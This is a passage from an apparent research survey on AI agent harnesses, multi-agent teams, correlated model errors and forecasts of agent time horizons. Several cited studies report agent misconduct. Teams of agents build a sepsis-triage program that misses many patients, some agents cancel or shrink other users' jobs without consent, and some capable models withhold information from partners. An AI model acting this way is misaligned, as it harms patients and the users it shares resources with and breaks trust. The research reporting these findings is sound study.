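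Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another harness, Goose. Goose's figure looks too low. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, it is roughly 750 tokens per turn. The fixed instructions in mini-SWE-agent alone are longer than that, and each call should also include the history. Goose's count probably leaves out text that OpenCode's includes, so the real ratio is likely to be much smaller. Vats and Golev list different counting methods as one possible cause of the gap.

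### When the effect depends on the pairing

A score often can't be divided between the model and the harness because the effect of each depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. DeepSeek and Qwen, two of the models in Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, are an example. The DeepSeek scores are averages over two runs, and the Qwen scores come from one.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Change with OpenCode |
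|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | −9.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.6% | +1.8 points |
| DeepSeek's lead | 2.5 points | 13.5 points | |

DeepSeek's lead is 2.5 points in one harness and 13.5 in the other, and neither figure is the model's true contribution. If the limit on response length caused the difference between the two leads, changing that setting might remove most of it.

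Training can also create an interaction between model and harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models' scores changed much less. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a company such as Anthropic could improve its model and harness together in a way that outsiders can't match. That may happen, but neither METR nor Arjmandi found an overall advantage for developers' own harnesses.

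*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a possible interaction between model and harness when agents must follow banking conduct rules. It tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases. The model qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four, at 93.6%, in a harness where a reviewer checked the answer, but the least compliant, at 82.1%, in one where it could consult the rules only by searching for them. The choice of harness had no detectable effect on deepseek-v4.1-flash. The overall test for an interaction gave p = 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive.

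Interactions limit what an evaluation in one harness can establish about models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures this with a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the results track the models' average performance over many harnesses perfectly. With an unlimited number of tasks from one benchmark, this reliability would be

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MH / n)

Here σ²_M is the variance between models' average performance, σ²_MH is the variance that comes from particular pairings of model and harness, and n is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, reliability is 0.5 with one harness and 0.75 with three. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula, because adding tasks can't remove an advantage that a model has only in one harness.

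On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, the model ranking had a reliability of only 0.148, and unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.153. The ranking of complete agents had a reliability of at least 0.935 on all nine benchmarks. A leaderboard may therefore be a good guide to which agent to use even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

### Do harness gains shrink as models improve?

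On a fixed benchmark, the gain from a better harness inevitably shrinks somewhat as models improve, because a model near 100% has little left to gain. Comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, is fairer than comparing percentage points. A harness that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises a score of 50% to 60%, but a score of 90% only to 93%.

There is also evidence that the gap between harnesses shrinks with stronger models even when scores are well below the maximum. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 software issues from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%.

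The trend could easily be noise, since the fall was only about 3 points on 300 tasks. It also wasn't steady, as the weakest DeepSeek model gained little from OpenCode and the models in the middle gained more. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't use a complex harness properly, while a strong one can manage without it.

On more open-ended work, the pattern reversed. In ProgramBench, agents write whole programs from scratch, and only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full set of 200 tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%. A smaller test of tasks that use existing code also favored the stronger models. The pattern may have reversed because developers have trained recent models heavily on repairing software issues, so these models need less help from the harness with that job.

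On *LongHarness Bench*, weaker models gained more from their best harness. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5%, GLM-5.3 from 9.5% to 42.5%, and GPT-5.6-sol from 60% to 68%. Gemini 3.8 Flash started at 10%, close to GLM-5.3, but rose only to 25%, so a model's starting score did not fully predict how much a harness would help.

The software company Ramp ran 13 models, each in its developer's harness and in a generic harness with only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a post by the blogger micjm (2026), reports that more capable models' scores tended to drop less in the generic harness. Capability accounted for about 30% of the variation in the size of the drop (p = 0.051).

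With only 13 models, these figures are compatible with anything from almost no correlation to a very strong one. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder only 0.8, though their capability scores were nearly equal, at 42 and 41. The developer may also matter more than capability. The two largest losses were for OpenAI models, while two of the three smallest changes were for Anthropic models, including a gain of 3.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Models from one company share a harness and much of their training, so the 13 results aren't fully independent.

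Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, and concluded that the results contradicted this. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest of three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more elaborate harnesses. But this finding depends on excluding the crashed runs. If they count as failures, the gap between harnesses is 14 points for Opus and 20 for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model. On the easier questions, the gap was also larger for Haiku (23 points) than for Opus (13 points).

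Starace also turned off the models' reasoning before answering, so an elaborate harness that makes the model plan may have helped more than it would in normal use. The experiment is therefore not strong evidence that better models gain more from a harness, though it does count against a simple rule that they gain less. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both leading models at the time, had gaps of 6 and 17 points on the harder questions.

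Zheng and colleagues' results allow a better controlled comparison because every model ran three times in the same harnesses. Moving from GenericAgent to Hermes Agent multiplied the odds of success by 2.7 for the weakest model, 1.6 for the middle one and 1.8 for the strongest. The weakest model gained the most, but the gain did not keep shrinking from the middle model to the strongest.

Together, these experiments suggest that stronger models need less help from the harness on familiar, well-defined tasks. The results for the repaired tool interface, and for the MAPLE memory on its longer tasks, also fit this pattern. There is much less evidence that the harness stops helping stronger models on difficult or unfamiliar work. Because users also give stronger models harder jobs, the value of a good harness in practice may fall more slowly than scores on a fixed benchmark suggest.

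## Many agents running on the same model

A harness can also run several agents at once on one frozen model, each with its own instructions, tools and history. These agents share the weights θ in the formula for the agent loop and differ only in the text they receive. Such a team is one large harness, so the ceiling V*(W) on all harnesses also applies to it.

### What a team can add

The most obvious benefit of running many agents on the same model is speed. If a program has eight independent modules, eight agents can write them at the same time, although this doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

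A team can also take in more text than one context window holds. Suppose eight agents each read 150,000 tokens of company filings and write a 2,000-token summary. A coordinating agent then reads 16,000 tokens of summaries instead of the original 1.2 million tokens, which would not fit in a 200,000-token window. The coordinator can't use anything the summaries leave out.

Teams can also divide labor. One agent may have instructions to write code and another to look for security holes. Both use the same weights, so the second agent knows no more about security than the first, but its prompt makes it more likely to apply what it knows.

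A single agent could achieve most of this by doing the jobs one after another, with a fresh context for each, but it would take longer. Neither arrangement can supply a fact that no tool provides or a skill that no prompt can bring out of the model.

### Selecting and voting

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues extend their argument about frozen weights to teams. Suppose that k agents attempt one task, agent i in its own harness C_i, and that a selector keeps the best result. If V*(W, C_i) is the best result agent i can reach, the best the selector can reach is

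max_i V*(W, C_i)

That is the best agent's ceiling. More agents may help the team reach it sooner, but the selector can only choose among results the agents produced. This equality holds for each task separately. Over many tasks, a selector with a perfect verifier can achieve a higher total than any single agent, as in the earlier example of harnesses A and B.

Without a verifier, a team can take a majority vote. If all the agents that fail a task give the same wrong answer, the vote is right on every task exactly when fewer than half the agents fail each task. In a team of three, at most one can fail each task.

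In the example below, agents A, B and C each solve four of six tasks, and only the pattern of their failures changes.

| Tasks A fails | Tasks B fails | Tasks C fails | Solved by majority vote | Solved with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 4 | 4 |

When no two agents fail the same task, the vote solves every task. In the second row, two of the three agents fail each of tasks 1, 2 and 3, and the vote does worse than any agent alone. In the last row, the agents all fail the same tasks, so the vote does no better than a single agent.

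Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured the overlap among 30 agents on their 55 software issues. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet or Claude Haiku 4.5, and in later rounds it received no feedback, its previous patch, or that patch plus a list of failing tests. Each of the six combinations of model and feedback ran five times. On 23 of the 55 issues (42%), a majority of the agents failed, and every round had at least one issue that none of the 30 solved.

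Programs can't vote, so 42% is the error of a hypothetical vote, and it depends heavily on which agents were in the pool. Haiku solved fewer than half of the tasks, and when all 15 Haiku agents failed a task, one more failure was enough for a majority. Sonnet solved 85% to 89%, so one Sonnet agent would have done much better than the vote.

This experiment barely tested diversity. All the agents used models from one vendor, in two tiers, and the three feedback conditions had no detectable effect, so the pool contained little more than two distinct kinds of agent. The experiment shows that rerunning one model family repeats its failures, but not whether models from different vendors would fail on different tasks.

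### Errors that models share

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies it to language models:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of voters, ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two votes, and N_eff is the number of independent voters that would be equally useful. With ρ = 0.4, ten voters are as useful as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more voters cannot raise N_eff above 2.5.

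For copies of one model, ρ can be close to 1. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) sampled the same models repeatedly on approve-or-reject decisions. The median correlation was 1.00, and a vote of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

Using models from different vendors reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

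Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Among models from different developers, κ rose with accuracy.

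Newer models also seem to make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used frontier models as judges of other models' answers. Judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Pairs of one frontier and one open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07, so some combinations are much more diverse than others.

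Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that pairwise correlations are the wrong thing to measure. If β is the share of tasks on which every model fails, no vote or selector that returns one of the models' answers can score above 1 − β. Pairwise correlations don't determine β. In both the second and third rows of the three-agent example, each pair of agents shares exactly one failure, but only in the third row do all three agents fail on the same task.

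Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, so the share that every model failed (β) was 5.2%, more than twice what the pairwise correlations predicted. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. The answer key could also be wrong for some of the 17, in which case correct answers would have been marked as failures.

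Often the larger problem is identifying the right answer when at least one model has produced it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 15 models on a set of legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Chen also tried four ways of predicting which model to use for each question, and none recovered more than about a tenth of the possible gain.

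Combining models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a test of mixed models in which reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent.

### When coordination helps

Agents that divide a task, rather than all attempting it, can gain from working together even if they share every weakness. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested when they do. Their 260 configurations combined six benchmarks, nine models from three companies and five architectures. One architecture was a single agent. The others were independent agents whose outputs the harness simply joined, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals,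 and a hybrid of the last two. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the study's preprint, gives these average scores:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
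| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |

The two extremes differ because one task divides naturally and the other does not. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings, and a third its operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent built a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The multi-agent team gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although both were available at once, and used its budget on messages.

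The single agent's score was the main predictor. In the fitted model, ignoring smaller terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The effect changes from positive to negative at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. A single agent that already does well leaves less to gain, while the cost of coordination remains.

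The threshold's position is uncertain because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The −0.236 was also no longer significant once the analysis accounted for there being only six benchmarks. Better evidence for the threshold is that it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, though each configuration had only 20 tasks. The journal article calls it a practical rule, not a universal law. WorkBench is an exception in the table, and Terminal-Bench shows that a low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain.

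Coordination also tended to hurt performance more on tasks with many tools. Among the architectures, independent agents did worst on five of the six benchmarks. Their work was not checked before the harness combined it.

All the architectures had the same token budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so adding agents left less reasoning for each. The single agent took about 7 turns and the hybrid team about 44. This is a fair test of how to spend a small budget, but many current agents use millions of tokens on one job, and a team might do better with that many.

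### Who checks the whole

How a team divides its work can also change which goals it pursues. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one agent with a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. The team's project manager split the job into modules and gave them to eight coders.

One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

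Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But on a second job, building a news recommender that had to balance attracting readers against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Capability therefore didn't predict how much safety a model would lose in a team.

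Across the models, a single agent caught 24 points more sepsis cases than a team. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Among runs that matched on these three behaviors, the gap was only 4 points.

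This analysis can't prove that the behaviors caused the gap, because runs with those behaviors may also differ in other ways. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended. On the recommender, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Directly changing the team gives better evidence. Making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to edit any file, increased the share of sepsis cases that were caught by 26 percentage points. A safety specification written by the manager increased it by 15 points, and combining the two increased it by 32. Code reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A similar combination worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

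The coders' behavior was defensible in itself. Users generally want an agent to stay within its assigned task, and an agent that rewrites everyone else's files can also cause harm.

### Agents with different users

The agents in these teams had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that act for different people but draw on the same resource. It compared these agents with a single coordinator that served all the users in 77 scenarios.

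In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a token budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible plan's value.

| Model | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages | Team that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when their lead was instructed to rank jobs by value.

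Having a lead agent made no difference when agents placed group orders and bookings, because the agent placing the order often hadn't read its messages. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of cases the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context only 47% to 67% of the time. The researchers reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honored the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they were rerun without this block.

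In a third setting, a fully booked clinic, clearer instructions raised the share of urgent patients whom Opus 5 teams handled successfully from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator handled 84.3% successfully, but it did not have the new instructions, so the teams' higher score isn't evidence that teams are better at the job.

Agents with the same weights and the same input can also crowd onto the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 with the model Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. When all nine agents got the same number, the average was 5.12 with Sol and 5.50 with Gemini. The different numbers hardly changed how often agents made each choice overall,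 but each group had a better mix of choices.

### Separating the model from the organization

The safety lead, the block on unread messages and the different numbers all changed results while the weights stayed the same, so their effects come from how the team is organized. To find the model's effect, an experimenter has to keep the organization fixed and change the weights.

Some differences in conduct pass that test. In the shared-budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because Sonnet 5 judged whether users had consented, and Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges favor models similar to themselves. Runs in which agents interfered with others' jobs this way usually scored higher, so a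 group's score alone can hide the behavior.

Willingness to cooperate also varies between models, and more capable models are not always more cooperative. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gave OpenAI's o3 and the weaker o3-mini identical instructions to maximize their group's revenue. Groups of o3 agents reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups of o3-mini agents reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from their partners even though they gained nothing by doing so.

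Other effects depend on the combination of model and setup. The different numbers that helped Sol and Gemini did not help Haiku, which made the same choice in every condition. The team design that lowered Mythos Preview's score on the sepsis task by 59 points lowered Sonnet 4.6's by only one.

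## Forecasting what agents on a given model will be able to do

An agent can become more capable when its users switch to a stronger model, engineers improve the harness, or users put more computing power into each task. These are worth forecasting separately because different people control them. Model developers decide when to release a stronger model, almost anyone can improve a harness, and each user decides how much computing power to use.

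When time horizons measure ability, the three gains add up as doublings:

log₂(H₁ / H₀) = m + h + b

Here H₀ is the agent's current horizon, H₁ is its future horizon, and m, h and b are the doublings from the new model, the better harness and the bigger budget. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a forecaster expects m = 1.5, h = 0.2 and b = 0.5. These total 2.2 doublings, for a horizon of about 18 hours. Without the new model, the forecast is 6.5 hours.

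The three gains also affect one another. A strong model may benefit less from the harness or more from a large budget, so their sum is exact only if the forecaster measures each gain with the earlier ones in place.

### Why ability rises in steps

A coding service might run 10,000 agents on one model, each with its own task, notes and instructions. If the service changes the model's name in a settings file, all 10,000 agents use the new weights from their next call and keep their notes and tools. The same release may reach agents at thousands of other companies, in many harnesses, within days.

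The ability of such a population therefore stays almost level between releases and jumps when the agents switch to a new model. If horizons double every 3.6 months on average and a developer releases a model every four months, each release multiplies the horizon by about 2.2. Just before a switch, a smooth curve through the releases would overestimate the agents' horizon by nearly that factor.

In practice, the steps from one model to the next are irregular and hard to measure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, which was two months older, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Some users also stay on an older version after a new release to keep its behavior predictable.

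### What a better harness adds to a fixed model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements that developers make after the main training. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same rise in score. If S(T) is the score of a model trained with T operations, and S₊(T) is its score with the improvement, the gain is the number g for which

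S(g × T) = S₊(T)

Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 50% with a search tool. If a model trained with five times as much compute scores 50% without the tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published work on tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among solutions, and generated training data. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning, where required, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

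These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Harnesses were crude in 2023, so there was more room for improvement, and some of the improvements changed the model's weights. The unit also has limits. No amount of training would teach a model tomorrow's exchange rates, so g is undefined for a tool that looks them up. And two improvements with a gain of 5 each may fix the same failures, so that their combined gain is much less than 25.

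In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding harness, with one open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. They ran the model on their own server so that its weights could not change. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with an average of 30.5%. One of the earliest releases scored the 39%, and the correlation between release order and score was weak and not significant (ρ = 0.208, p = 0.231). Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Newer releases sent longer instructions and took more turns.

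Much of the spread in scores may be noise. The two runs of a release gave different results on about 12% of the tasks. At that rate, the highest and lowest scores among 35 equally good releases would typically be about 10 points apart, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues observed a gap of 16. The changes in token use are easier to trace. One release rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presented their output, and token use rose by 52% while the score stayed at 26%. The project's automatic tests passed because they checked whether the code ran, not how well the agent worked.

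With 50 tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. The ten-minute limit on each attempt may also have hurt the newer releases, because they took more turns. Still, the result is a reason not to expect gains as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's from every harness, since that system started from a much cruder one than Qwen Code. A forecaster can expect a large gain from repairing a bad harness, but much less from the next few months of updates to a good one.

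### What a bigger budget adds

Giving an agent more tokens per task can matter more than either, at least on some tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a test by Lyptus Research on 291 hacking tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Horizons on these tasks have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this increase of about 1.8 doublings means that five times the tokens raised the horizon about as much as ten months of new models.

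The next fivefold increase may add much less. In METR's earlier test, giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon. Extra tokens may be unusually useful in hacking because an agent can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and keep trying if it hasn't. In the Qwen Code experiment, agents used about 698,000 tokens on the tasks they failed and 259,000 on those they solved, so a large share of the tokens went to failed attempts.

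Budgets can also grow quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of agent computing a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. The 90th percentile was $23,000, roughly double the month before. These totals don't translate directly into b, because a researcher can double their spending by running agents on twice as many tasks, with the same budget for each.

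### What new models add

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's latest estimates, from November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of longer tasks with checkable answers. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, and 196 days over its whole series of models.

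The choice among these trends makes a large difference to a forecast for a year ahead.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year after 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | about 270 hours |
| 131 days | 7 times | about 190 hours |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | about 100 hours |

Newer models also did better in other tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026) covers three kinds of coding work, and over eight months every Claude Opus release from 4.1 to 4.7 beat the one before it on all three. By contrast, scores stayed flat across 35 harness releases. Each of these comparisons used only 30 tasks.

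The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human timings were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date at which agents reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

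A bigger worry is that the tasks may not resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that they don't, and quotes METR in support. In the original test, software scored every task, no task involved other agents, and few penalized mistakes or required the agent to use a limited resource well. METR's November update added tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

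Data from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' time horizon on this work was therefore probably about two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Success varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

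Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a wider gap at higher reliability. Agents at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and agents at Google did so on tasks of about 9 minutes. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who don't know the particular project, and an expert who does may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four.

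The same data cast more doubt on the level than on the trend. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend would predict a nearly fourfold increase. Naam reports that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. For work where failure has serious consequences, a forecast should start from task lengths of minutes rather than hours, and probably assume slower growth.

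### How earlier forecasts turned out

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published a forecast for January 2026 that is specific enough to score. They used two steps:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best models' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line over time. The logistic function σ turns a rating into a benchmark score between 0 and 1. The numbers c, d, e and f are fitted to past models.

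The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best available one. They differed this much because the choice of harness strongly affected scores at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the researchers' own simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, 80.9%, according to *The Four-Point Gap* (2026), a newsletter article. The forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high. That is a good result for a year-ahead forecast, since the method's typical error was about 9.5 points when Pimpale and colleagues tested it on past models over much shorter periods.

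The forecast for a simple harness was much less accurate. Mini-SWE-Agent, the minimal harness described earlier, reportedly scores about 74%. If that score dates from around the same time, the forecast of 54% was about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best harnesses to be 33 points ahead of a simple one, but the actual lead was closer to 7. They had warned that their method left out models that reason at length before answering. This may explain the error, because such models do some of what elaborate harnesses used to do.

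They also forecast scores of 55% to 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert in machine-learning research. Judging those forecasts fairly would require results from comparable harnesses.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its writer's earlier prediction of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. It concludes that the prediction was too low, because Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, but METR measured it on new tasks, so the reason for the match is uncertain.

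### An example with open-weight models

Forecasts for agents on open-weight models usually start from the best closed models and subtract a lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days earlier a proprietary model reached the same benchmark score. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months on general ability in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, as Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and find it harder to train on the outputs of American models.

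If open-weight models follow the same trend with a lag of L months, and horizons double every D months, then

H_open = H_closed × 2^(−L/D)

The table starts from a closed model with METR's 27-hour horizon.

| Lag | Basis | D = 3.6 months | D = 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka, December 2026 | 15 hours | 17 hours |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, general ability | 12 hours | 14 hours |
| 6.5 months | Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 8 hours | 9 hours |
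| 9 months | Possible future lag, Tom's Hardware | 5 hours | 6 hours |

These horizons are illustrations, because nobody measured the lags on METR's tasks, and a lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. On SWE-bench Verified, where the leading scores had bunched together by February 2026, Brain Drip puts the best open-weight model 0.7 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. The lag may also be longer for the kind of work that time horizons describe. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found recent open-weight models four to seven months behind, and further behind on long tasks than on narrow ones.

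A user's token budget can matter as much as the lag between open-weight and closed models. In the Lyptus test, open-weight models were 5.7 months behind closed ones, while five times the tokens improved GPT-5.3 Codex's results by about as much as ten months of progress. If an open-weight model benefited as much, a user willing to pay for the extra tokens could overtake someone running a newer closed model on a small budget, though that person could raise their budget too.

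### What could break these forecasts

A harness can go a long time without using one of its model's abilities. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on BrowseComp-Plus jumped once its harness cut off overlong search results. If someone discovers an equally large improvement that suits most harnesses and tasks, agents on every existing model could improve within days, including those on much older open-weight models. Qwen Code's flat record doesn't rule this out, since it covers only one team's changes over a few months.

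Forecasts based on release dates would also fail if models' weights were updated during use. Cursor already retrains on live use, which is a step in that direction. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback. With frequent updates of this kind, models would change in many small steps instead of a few large ones. If each customer had separate weights, agents on the same model could also come to differ in ability.

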